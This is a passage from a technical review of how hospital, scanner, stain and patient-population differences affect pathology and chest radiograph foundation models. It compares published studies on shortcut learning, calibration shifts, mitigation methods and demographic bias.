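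*V* measures how strongly diagnosis and hospital are associated in the training labels, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. *a*(*V*) is the accuracy after training on those labels, and *π* is the accuracy of guessing. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% gives *g* = −1, because 50% is no better than guessing. A fall from 95% to 79% is larger in percentage points but gives a *g* of only about −0.36.

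Encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. A developer could therefore use CRoMa to identify risky encoders before training a classifier. CRoMa was less predictive when the test patches came from hospitals outside the training set, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85. Performance at such hospitals matters most for a classifier sold to many hospitals.

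Pathologists diagnose patients from whole slides, so errors on single patches might cancel out. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six encoders and four diagnostic tasks. They classified each slide by combining its patch embeddings in a small trainable network. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation between diagnosis and hospital in the training data rose, so combining patches did not remove the problem. Some of their training sets were very small; the breast cancer task had only 39 slides of the rarer subtype.

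Encoders pretrained to represent whole slides have the same weakness. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Three had negative medians, and the fourth, PRISM, had a median of 0.26. When diagnosis and hospital were correlated, the two encoders with the lowest medians lost the most above-chance accuracy (18.9% and 24.5%), while PRISM lost 7.8%.

### No comparison without pretraining

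These experiments show that hospital signatures survive pretraining, but not whether pretraining makes a classifier more or less vulnerable to them, because none of the studies trained a network from scratch on the same correlated labels. Such a network could learn the same shortcut, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did, which had been pretrained only on photographs before training on labelled radiographs. It might also recognise tumour less well and depend more on the stain.

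DINOv2-B is a useful control for the choice of pretraining images, but it was itself extensively pretrained. A good margin also does not make it a good diagnostic encoder. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a version of DINOv2 and an older network, both trained on photographs, did much worse than their own pathology method, both at hospitals in the training data and at new ones.

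Qu and Xie's large gain in accuracy at new hospitals on Camelyon17 suggests that pretraining can help despite the hospital signature. To find out whether it also protects against shortcuts, researchers would have to train the same network with and without pretraining at each level of correlation, then test the two versions on balanced data and on data from new hospitals. Both versions would need full fine-tuning, because a linear probe on an untrained encoder would be too weak a comparison.

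### Signatures of individual slides

Embeddings can also reveal which slide a patch came from, even within one hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench to measure this, using 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies. All nine patients were from Radboud, a Dutch hospital, so differences between hospitals do not affect the results. The task was to classify each patch as benign tissue or one of three cancer patterns, numbered 3 to 5. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 affects whether a patient needs treatment or only monitoring.

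The embeddings of seven encoders revealed the source slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% by guessing. A simple classifier was 71.5% to 79.6% accurate when trained on patches from the slide it was tested on, but 47.2% to 59.7% accurate when trained on the other eight slides. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

The slides' different mixtures of tissue explain part of that drop. Always choosing each slide's most common class would give an average accuracy of 55%, while always choosing pattern 4, the most common class overall, would give 46%. Several encoders were barely better than this on unfamiliar slides. Patients' tumours also differ in ways unrelated to stain or scanner, and an encoder should represent some of those differences. With nine slides, the benchmark cannot separate these causes.

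Its results do show that a signature consists of more than colour. When Ebbert and Della Corte converted the patches to greyscale, the slide was still easy to identify, and accuracy on unfamiliar slides fell by only 0.5 to 4 points. They suggest that texture and file compression also reveal the slide.

HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, did best on unfamiliar slides, but its features also revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from. A strong signature can therefore coexist with relatively good performance on new slides. HistoEncoder also processed larger patches than the other encoders, an advantage unrelated to its pretraining.

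### Larger and more varied pretraining data

Sources disagree on whether the problem will shrink as developers pretrain on more slides from more laboratories. BIFOLD reports that larger models pretrained on more diverse data were among the most robust in PathoROB. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of pretraining data and the robustness index. By contrast, *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that the hospital and scanner outweigh biology regardless of training data scale or model size.

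In the Camelyon table, the number of pretraining slides correlates only weakly with median CRoMa (rank correlation of about 0.2 across the 20 pathology encoders). Hibou-L, pretrained on more than a million slides, has the lowest median, while H0-mini, pretrained on 6,093, is among the best. However, H0-mini benefited indirectly from a larger collection, because its developers trained it to imitate H-optimus-0, which was pretrained on 500,000 slides.

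Comparing successive versions of the same encoder is fairer, and the results are mixed. From Virchow to Virchow2, the number of slides doubled and the median rose from 0.16 to 0.20. From UNI to UNI2-h, the number of slides more than tripled and the median rose from −0.03 to 0.04. From Phikon to Phikon-v2, the number of slides grew almost tenfold, but the median barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.21. The versions also differ in other ways, such as network size and training method.

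Pretraining on images from the test hospitals does not guarantee robustness either. GPFM is the only encoder in the table whose developers report using Camelyon slides in pretraining, and its median was −0.10. Midnight-12k and Phikon were both pretrained only on TCGA. Midnight-12k had the highest median on the TCGA dataset, 0.40, with the next best at 0.16, but Phikon scored 0.04.

To study this overlap, Grisi and colleagues compared the ratio *d*_OS/*d*_SO on TCGA slides of oesophageal cancer with the ratio on slides of the same disease from other sources. The ratio was larger on the TCGA slides by a factor of 2.5 for Midnight-12k. The median factor was 1.36 for the nine encoders pretrained on TCGA and 1.26 for the other eleven. It was 1.21 even for DINOv2-B, which was not pretrained on any slides, so most of the increase came from the slides themselves and not from pretraining on them.

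### Learning from text

Some developers pretrain encoders to match images with captions. A caption is more likely to mention cell shape than the scanner, so this task rewards encoders less for representing which hospital an image came from.

The best evidence comes from comparing UNI with CONCHv1.5 in the Camelyon table. CONCHv1.5 began as a copy of UNI, and its developers then trained it on 1.26 million image-caption pairs. The median rose from −0.03 for UNI to 0.19 for CONCHv1.5, and the share of patches at or below zero fell from 65.1% to 17.4%. Diagnosis accuracy fell slightly, from 98.2% to 97.1%. The median also rose on the other two datasets, from 0.05 to 0.15 on TCGA and from 0.17 to 0.39 on oesophageal tissue. These increases are much larger than those between successive versions of UNI or Virchow. However, the captioned images came from publications and teaching materials, so greater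 variety in the images may have contributed along with the text.

Carretero and colleagues likewise found that the hospital dominated the embeddings of CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained with text, less than those of the four trained only on images. To measure the effect on diagnosis, they averaged each classifier's accuracy over training sets with correlations from 0 to 1. With the simpler of two ways to combine patches, CONCH scored 88.8% and KEEP 85.7% in the breast cancer task, while the other four scored between 61.7% and 67.2%. In the lymph node task with the same method, CONCH again had the highest score, 79.1%, but KEEP had the lowest, 54.8%. Training with text therefore does not guarantee robustness, and this average is also higher for encoders that are simply more accurate on balanced data.

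Zhang and colleagues went further and made written descriptions part of the embedding process:

1. Virchow2 groups the patches of one slide into clusters of similar tissue.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, describes the tissue in each cluster, with instructions to leave out colour and brightness.
3. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding.
4. Each patch receives a weighted average of these embeddings, according to how similar it is to each cluster.

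The clustering takes place within a single slide, where all patches share much the same signature, so the signature has little influence on how they are grouped.

Zhang and colleagues tested the text-based method on a reversed test set like the one Kömen and colleagues used. When hospital and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in the training data, the AUC of the ordinary pathology encoders fell to nearly zero, so they gave almost every normal patch a higher tumour score than almost every tumour patch. The text-based method kept a nearly perfect AUC on Camelyon16. Its AUC fell on lung cancer slides, but it was the only method to stay above 0.5.

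These are the largest improvements in any of the shortcut experiments, but they come from only 56 lymph node slides and 30 lung slides. Gemini's training data are not public and may include some of these images, although the researchers chose datasets published without accompanying text. Two open-weight models did worse than Gemini on the lung slides, so the result depends on which model writes the descriptions.

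### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Laboratories can also try to remove the hospital signature from the images without changing the encoder. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each patch to match a reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours, while the Macenko method estimates the amount of each dye and rescales it.

Kömen and colleagues applied both normalisation methods before embedding the patches. Linear probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon16 and over 80% on the lung slides for most encoders. Normalisation reduced the accuracy of nearest-neighbour voting more, which suggests that it removes the most prominent part of the signature but leaves weaker parts. In the shortcut experiment, normalisation improved accuracy most when the correlation was strong, but accuracy remained below chance when the correlation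 was perfect.

Stain normalisation helps even less with ordinary transfer to a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues found that the Macenko method either slightly improved or slightly reduced the pathology encoders' accuracy at the new hospital. *SemaNorm* (2026) also reports that conventional normalisation shifts the embeddings even of encoders already robust to staining, and may alter information about the tissue.

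Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the images. A common method, ComBat, shifts and rescales each number in the embedding so that its average and spread match across hospitals. It is meant to preserve biological differences, but as with adversarial training, this becomes harder the more strongly diagnosis and hospital are correlated. If all the tumour slides came from one hospital, the data would not show which part of the difference between hospitals to remove.

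Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat in 48 combinations of encoder, task and method of combining patches. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of them, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. The score rose by an average of 1.6 points in the lymph node task and fell by an average of 2.3 in the breast cancer task. CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders with the weakest hospital signatures, had the largest losses in the breast cancer task, between 4.0 and 8.5 points. ComBat seems to have removed mostly useful information from these two encoders.

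Adversarial training generally reduced accuracy at new hospitals when Zhang and colleagues tried it on pathology slides. It had not reliably helped when Bouaziz and Chebouba tried it on chest radiographs.

Kömen and colleagues' analysis helps explain why such corrections have limited success. They calculated the directions in which each encoder's embeddings vary most. For UNI and Phikon, the first ten directions were almost as good as the full embedding for identifying the hospital, and for two other encoders the first 20 to 30 were enough. The signature was spread over many of these directions, so removing one or two would not erase it.

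PathoROB's developers got better results with corrections that did not retrain the encoder. BIFOLD reports that these corrections substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by hospital signatures. But Ebbert and Della Corte note that even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. Retraining the encoder seems to change its embeddings more, since *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

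## Tests on the same tissue scanned or stained differently

Researchers isolate acquisition shift by scanning the same glass slide on several machines. The tissue and the diagnosis stay the same, so a consistent difference in a classifier's output must come from the scanner or its software. Researchers can detect errors without knowing the correct diagnosis, because if a classifier labels a slide malignant on one scanner and benign on another, one of the labels must be wrong.

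The effect of staining is harder to isolate than the effect of scanning. Researchers can cut neighbouring sections from one block of tissue and stain each differently, but the sections do not contain exactly the same cells. They can also alter an image by computer, which keeps every cell in place but includes only the changes they chose to simulate.

### Early tests

Navarro and colleagues (2021) compared self-supervised and fully supervised networks under synthetic corruption in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*. They found the self-supervised networks more robust at detecting pneumonia on X-rays and outlining organs in CT scans. Synthetic corruption is easy to produce and fully controlled, but a real scanner changes colour, sharpness and compression together, in ways that added noise or blur may not resemble.

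Differences between real scanners can greatly affect performance. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) tested a standard detector of mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count when grading breast cancer. Detectors trained and tested on the same scanner had an average F1 score of 0.683, while those trained on one scanner and tested on another averaged 0.325. An F1 score of 1 means that a detector finds every mitotic figure without false alarms. However, the scanners had digitised different patients' tumours, so the tissue varied as well as the scanner.

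*Mind the Gap* (2022) tested whether self-supervised pretraining on images from several scanners would help a network outline tumours more consistently across scanners. The embeddings from different scanners moved steadily closer together during pretraining, but a network that started from the pretrained encoder still outlined tumours much better on some scanners than on others. One explanation the paper offers is that scanner-specific features bypassed the aligned embedding through the network's side connections.

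### Stable rankings and shifting probabilities

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Two were different Grundium models, one was a Philips, and two were the same Hamamatsu model. They tested 14 encoders without retraining them, 13 pretrained on pathology images and one on ImageNet. For each encoder, they trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict the tumour's grade and whether it had each of three receptors that guide treatment. They repeated the training ten times with different data splits.

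AUC was largely stable across scanners. The main exception was grading, where most encoders did worse on the Grundium Ocus20, which has half the magnification of the other machines. The ImageNet network had much lower AUCs than the large pathology encoders on every task, so pretraining on tissue helped the encoders rank patients.

The probabilities were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, the points would lie along the diagonal, but for most pairs of scanners they deviated from it systematically. The two identical Hamamatsu models agreed closely, so ordinary variation between scans does not explain the shift. The analysis does not compare the probabilities with patients' true status, so it does not show which scanner's probabilities are right. But when the probabilities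 from two scanners differ systematically for the same patients, at most one set can be well calibrated.

To see how often the final answer changed, the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement between scanners and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If a classifier calls 10% of slides positive on every scanner, chance alone produces 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. In the study, kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one receptor, HER2, to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another, the oestrogen receptor. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, the two encoders trained with text, were the most consistent on four of the five tasks but not among the best by AUC.

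### How a stable AUC can hide missed cases

Suppose a new scanner lowers every log-odds score by 0.8. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a cancer that scored 0.60 on the old scanner has a log-odds of 0.41. On the new scanner this becomes −0.39, a probability of about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier now misses this cancer and every other cancer that scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on the old scanner. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients' scores has not changed.

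The table shows the effect on a whole clinic if log-odds scores on the old scanner follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 1.125 for patients with cancer and −1.125 for those without.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cancers detected | 77% | 59% |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 77% | 90% |

A shift of this kind arises if the new scanner moves every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. A linear classifier computes its log-odds as *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the embedding, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. If the scanner changes *h* to *h* + *δ*, every patient's log-odds changes by *w* · *δ*. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives some evidence that scanners act roughly like this. In plots of one encoder's embeddings of the same tissue scanned on different machines, the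 clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions.

If the shift were identical for every patient, a hospital could correct it by adding 0.8 back to each score or lowering the threshold to 0.31. Such a shift would also leave the ordinary distances between patients' embeddings unchanged, so a test that only measures whether similar patients remain similar on the new scanner could miss it.

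### Lung, prostate and bowel cancer

Thiringer and colleagues studied one type of tissue, but other researchers have found disagreement between scanners in other types. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines, one of them at two magnifications, and predicted mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine treatment. They measured scanner bias with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a specimen's log-odds across scanners divided by the absolute value of their mean.

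For the five encoders tested, this coefficient averaged between 0.324 and 0.450, so a specimen's score typically varied by about a third or more of its average size. The coefficient becomes very large when the average log-odds is close to zero, so a few borderline specimens could dominate the result. But borderline specimens are also the ones whose classification is most likely to change with the scanner.

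Results for prostate cancer are more reassuring. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the cancer grades models gave to the same slides digitised on three scanners, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Average agreement was 0.905 for a classifier built on UNI, 0.929 for one built on Virchow2 and 0.956 for a task-specific model. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others moved by only one grade. The foundation models were no more consistent than the task-specific model.

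*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* tested eight encoders on bowel cancer slides from 2,875 patients. For each patient, a laboratory in Norway scanned one section on five machines, and the researchers compared these scans with another section of the same tumour prepared in Britain. They trained classifiers to predict whether a patient's outcome would be good or poor. With six of the encoders, two images from the same patient received the same prediction 90% to 93% of the time. Agreement was about 86% with Phikon-v2 and 80% with Hibou-L, two encoders whose embeddings of lymph node tissue also mainly reflected the hospital. Comparisons with the British section mix the effects of the scanner, the stain, section thickness and the exact piece of tissue.

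The same study found that scanner signatures carry over between groups of patients. A linear probe trained to recognise the five scanners from one trial's slides identified them from another trial's slides with 98.6% to 100% accuracy, depending on the encoder.

### Changing the stain

Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, changed the stain by computer. Their classifiers detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects the treatment of bowel cancer. The standard stain combines two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and the protocol changes them in three steps:

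1. From real slides prepared in different ways, the researchers measure each dye's colour and intensity.
2. A program separates each test image into the amounts of the two dyes at every pixel.
3. The program recombines the dyes with a different colour or intensity, leaving the tissue structure unchanged.

The separation works because dyes absorb light in proportion to their amount. Taking the negative logarithm of a pixel's brightness, relative to the brightness of the light source, gives its optical density, OD. The program then fits

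OD ≈ *i*_H *s*_H + *i*_E *s*_E + *i*_R *s*_R,

where *s*_H and *s*_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, *i*_H and *i*_E are their amounts, and the last term covers whatever the two dyes do not explain.

Schoenpflug and colleagues applied the protocol to 306 classifiers, using images from 738 patients. They had trained 300 of the classifiers themselves, without using the collection these images came from. On the original images, AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. For each classifier, they calculated the difference between its highest and lowest AUC across the original stain and four simulated ones. This difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, so the stain affected some classifiers much more than others.

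The stain usually had little effect on AUC. The median change was between −0.006 and +0.001, depending on the stain, but the worst drop was 0.078, when the two dyes had similar colours. More accurate classifiers tended to be less sensitive to the stain, but the correlation was weak, so a hospital can't assume that the classifier with the best AUC will also be the least sensitive to the stain. The correlation is given as −0.22 in the paper's abstract and −0.28 in its results.

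Classifiers built on UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than those built on Virchow2, although Virchow2 did best on de Jong and colleagues' robustness index. An encoder's ranking on a test of embeddings may therefore not predict how its classifiers respond to a new stain. The stain protocol measures only AUC, which would miss the kind of shift that Thiringer and colleagues found. Schoenpflug and colleagues list calibration as future work.

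Work on physical restaining suggests that adding a few slides with varied stains to a classifier's training data can recover part of the lost accuracy. Thiringer and colleagues cite a study of sarcomas by Chai and colleagues in which this happened.

### Training classifiers on matched scans

Carloni and colleagues used matched scans to make their EGFR classifiers more consistent. Their method, ScanGen, leaves the encoder unchanged but adds a small network that transforms its embeddings. One part of the training loss brings together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. A second part trains the classifier to predict the mutation. They used 54 specimens for the matching task and tested the classifiers on 224 others.

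| Encoder | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, ScanGen | Variation across scanners, ordinary training | Variation across scanners, ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

The comparison is fair because the ordinary classifiers also had the extra network and differed only in the training loss. Variation fell by 8% to 69%, and AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034. The AUC gains are small for 224 specimens and could be partly due to chance.

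The benefit will probably be smaller at a hospital whose scanner was not used in training. When Carloni and colleagues trained on only three scanners and tested on all six, variation fell by 27%. Training on different makes of scanner helped more than training on two similar Leica models.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* applied the idea on a larger scale. It kept the loss for matching embeddings and added a penalty for differences between the final predictions for the same section on different scanners. Agreement between scanners on predicted patient outcome rose above 95% for every encoder except Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement using the Virchow2 encoder rose from 83% to 97% and AUC from 0.64 to 0.73.

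These tests cover thousands of patients and measure clinical predictions as well as embeddings. However, training and testing used the same five scanner models. The strength of the extra losses also had to be tuned for each encoder and task, because giving agreement too much weight eventually reduced accuracy. Agreement across scanners doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that gave every patient the same answer would agree perfectly.

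### Retraining the encoder

ScanGen has to be trained again for each diagnostic task. Retraining the encoder would produce embeddings that developers could reuse for many tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrains the encoder with a method called SPECTRA. SPECTRA's training images come from PLISM, a public collection of images of tissue from 46 parts of the body, prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven machines.

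SPECTRA trains small add-on layers with less than 5% as many weights as the encoder, and needs no diagnostic labels. In each training step, the encoder receives images of the same 900 tissue locations under two combinations of scanner and stain. Given an image from the first combination, it has to find the image of the same location among the 900 from the second. Because all the candidates share one scanner and one stain, recognising either doesn't help it find the match.

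The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. Before SPECTRA, the seven encoders found the matching tissue on a different scanner 75% to 98% of the time, and afterwards they found it more than 99% of the time. Across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. These results cover new scanners and stains but not new tissue, because the tissue locations were the same as in training.

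SPECTRA also raised the PathoROB index by 0.048 to 0.366. This index measures whether disease or hospital has more influence on an embedding's nearest neighbours. The researchers used it to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. Average AUC on 38 classification tasks rose for all seven encoders, but calibration worsened for several.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 gained the most, rising from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals formed one cluster for the three hospitals that used the same scanner model and a separate cluster for each of the other two. Much of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore come from their scanners. After fine-tuning,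 the hospitals mixed together and the embeddings separated tumour from normal tissue instead.

The study also tested the encoders on 63 slide-level prediction tasks, including tumour grading and mutation prediction. The average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100 after fine-tuning, and all ten encoders improved, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed much useful information. However, these tasks did not compare the same slide on different scanners, and the paper acknowledges that its index does not directly measure robustness on specific clinical tasks. In a separate benchmark of small image patches, calibration error fell for five encoders and rose for the other five, so a better robustness index does not guarantee more reliable probabilities.

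Other researchers cannot yet reproduce the method. The SPECTRA paper notes that, as of September 2026, its developers had released two of the ten encoders but had not described the training data or objective.

### Distillation into smaller encoders

H0-mini is a smaller and more robust version of H-Optimus-0, made by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. In Thiringer and colleagues' tests, H0-mini's answers agreed across scanners more often than H-Optimus-0's. It also scored highest of all 14 encoders for preserving the distances between patients across scanners. But its probabilities still shifted between scanners, as they would if changing scanners moved all the embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction.

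In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) examined the same problem at a fixed threshold. They classified 4,435 cells from 150 breast tumours, 50 from each of three scanners, as mitotic figures or lookalikes. They trained on images from two scanners and tested on images from the third. As in Aubreville's study, each scanner's images came from different patients, so the results do not isolate the scanner's effect as cleanly as a rescanning experiment would.

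On the unseen scanner, the four teachers had F1 scores of 0.767 to 0.814, while a small network trained without a teacher scored 0.711. Distillation changed the small network's F1 by between −0.007 and +0.013, which is no more than chance could explain, but raised its AUC from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. The distilled network ranked cells better, but its threshold was wrong for the new scanner. On one scanner it classified 21% of cells as mitotic when 35% were.

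### Calibration from a few images

Gao and colleagues corrected the threshold without any labels from the new scanner. Both teacher and student score a few unlabelled images, and a program finds the single number that, added to all the student's log-odds, brings its probabilities closest to the teacher's. This kind of correction would fix the shift of 0.8 in the example.

For a student of H-Optimus-0, the correction raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, matching the score from a threshold chosen with labels from the new scanner. With one unlabelled image, the correction reached 0.740, while a threshold chosen from the labels on one image gave 0.646. The correction still worked when the researchers changed the proportion of mitotic figures. A simpler correction, which keeps the share of positive results the same as on the old scanners, then scored 0.061 to 0.083 lower.

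The correction can only be as good as the teacher, so UNI, whose own threshold was poor, improved its student by only 0.004. The correction also does not improve the ranking of cells. Retraining the student on unlabelled images from the new scanner raised F1 further, to 0.788, and most of the benefit of retraining came from the images rather than the teacher. Gao and colleagues tested this on recognising mitotic figures, a real diagnostic subtask, but not on diagnosing whole slides.

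*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control regions from the same slide to correct the embeddings instead of the final scores. The researchers tested it on 48 slides scanned on five machines. To measure the benefit of same-slide controls, they substituted regions from other slides scanned on the same machine and compared the distances between embeddings. Smaller distances alone do not show that fewer patients would receive a different diagnosis.

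## Tests on different patient populations

Testing on a different group of patients changes the anatomy and disease shown in the images, whereas rescanning a slide changes only the image of the same patient's tissue. A healthy baby's heart can fill more than half of the chest's width, which in an adult is usually a sign of enlargement. The mix of diseases also changes, since bronchiolitis is common in small children and rare in adults. The same disease may be much more common in one group than in another. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging* (Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs, 6.2% of the images from patients aged 60 or over show an enlarged heart, compared with 0.9% of those from younger patients.

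Training a model to ignore brightness, stain and sharpness does not remove the differences between patient populations. Pretraining can help with these differences only if the unlabelled images cover a wide range of patients, or if the learned features describe anatomy well at any age.

### From adults to children

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) measured how much worse chest radiograph classifiers trained on adults perform on children. They trained the classifiers on 11,894 images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of adult radiographs, and tested them on other adults from VinDr-CXR and on children from PediCXR. They used no images of children for training or for choosing between models. The classifiers predicted five labels: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding.

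Two of the six foundation models were pretrained on images alone, RAD-DINO on chest radiographs and DINOv2 on everyday photographs. The other four were pretrained to match images with text. The benchmark also included two older networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels. Inácio and colleagues adapted each encoder in three ways: training a linear probe, retraining the encoder's last block, and fine-tuning the whole encoder. The table gives the mean AUC over the five labels for the linear probe and full fine-tuning.

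| Encoder | Pretraining data | Adults, probe | Children, probe | Gap, probe | Children, fine-tuned | Gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Radiographs | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.131 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.127 | 0.765 | 0.159 |
| BiomedCLIP | Images and text from scientific papers | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.105 | 0.718 | 0.143 |
| BioViL-T | Radiographs and reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.414 | 0.682 | 0.197 |
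| DINOv2 | Photographs | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.262 | 0.711 | 0.136 |
| CLIP | Photographs and captions | 0.732 | 0.530 | 0.203 | 0.685 | 0.132 |
| DenseNet-121 | Labelled photographs | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.215 | 0.664 | 0.220 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Labelled photographs | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.276 | 0.508 | 0.246 |

Every encoder's AUC was at least 0.10 lower on children than on adults. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 offer the fairest comparison of pretraining on medical and general images because they share an architecture and a size. With a linear probe, RAD-DINO's AUC on children was 0.22 higher than DINOv2's, and its drop from adults to children was half as large. With full fine-tuning, its lead on children shrank to 0.077, and its drop was slightly larger than DINOv2's. Pretraining on radiographs therefore produced a better classifier for children, but it no longer reduced the drop after full fine-tuning on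 adult labels. REMEDIS showed much the same pattern on chest radiographs from a new hospital.

Pretraining on radiology reports as well as images made no consistent difference. MedCLIP did as well as RAD-DINO with a linear probe, while BioViL-T did worst of the six models. BioViL-T is the only one built on a ResNet-50, so its poor result may be due to its architecture.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder raised the average AUC on children from 0.607 to 0.690, but most of the gain came from encoders that had performed poorly before it. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did worse on children after fine-tuning. This roughly fits Kumar and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning a good encoder distorts its features.

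Some of these figures may be unreliable. An AUC of 0.392 is worse than guessing, and a loss of useful information alone would not explain that. Inácio and colleagues warn that some findings have few positive cases among the children. The mean weights the five labels equally, so a label with a handful of cases can change it substantially.

The drop also can't be attributed to age alone, because the children's and adults' images differed in source and labelling. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) report in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* that the two groups came from different Vietnamese hospitals. An adult training image counted as positive if any of three radiologists reported the finding, whereas one radiologist labelled each child's image. It is also not quite certain that everyone in the adult group was an adult, because VinDr-CXR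 records no age for 13,772 of its 18,000 images.

When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose encoders on 6,955 labelled radiographs of children, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, brought no significant benefit, although it helped on adults at higher resolution. Unlabelled images of children may be more useful. According to Inácio and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used such images to adapt a classifier trained on adults, which raised its AUC on children from 0.893 to 0.963.

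### Sex and race in chest radiograph encoders

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared a foundation model by Sellergren and colleagues with a conventional DenseNet-121. The study used 127,118 Stanford radiographs from Asian, Black and White patients, and resampled the test set so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence.

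The researchers first identified the three directions in which each model's embeddings varied most, which also separated sick patients from healthy ones. They then compared men with women, and each pair of racial groups, along each direction. The groups differed significantly in 10 of the 12 comparisons for the foundation model and in 4 of 12 for the DenseNet.

To see whether this affected diagnosis, they set each classifier's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% across all patients. For each group they then calculated

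*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, the foundation model's *J* for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below its average over all groups. For recognising radiographs with no finding, its *J* for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below. The DenseNet had smaller differences and better overall scores.

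This comparison gives reason for caution about that model, but it is weak evidence about self-supervision because the pretraining used labels. Software labelled each radiograph as normal or abnormal from its report, and a contrastive loss grouped the images by label. The comparison is also between a frozen encoder and a network trained end to end on Stanford images. Sellergren and colleagues offered access to the encoder only through an interface that returned embeddings, so outside researchers could not fine-tune it. More than 700,000 of its roughly 800,000 pretraining radiographs came from India, which may also have affected the results.

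Glocker and colleagues expected self-supervised encoders to show similar biases, because their training groups patients who look alike. The matching task gives a reason to expect this in the embeddings. Two crops of one radiograph usually share signs of the patient's sex, so recognising sex helps the encoder match them, just as recognising the hospital does. When an encoder is trained on normal and abnormal labels instead, recognising sex helps only to the extent that sex predicts abnormality.

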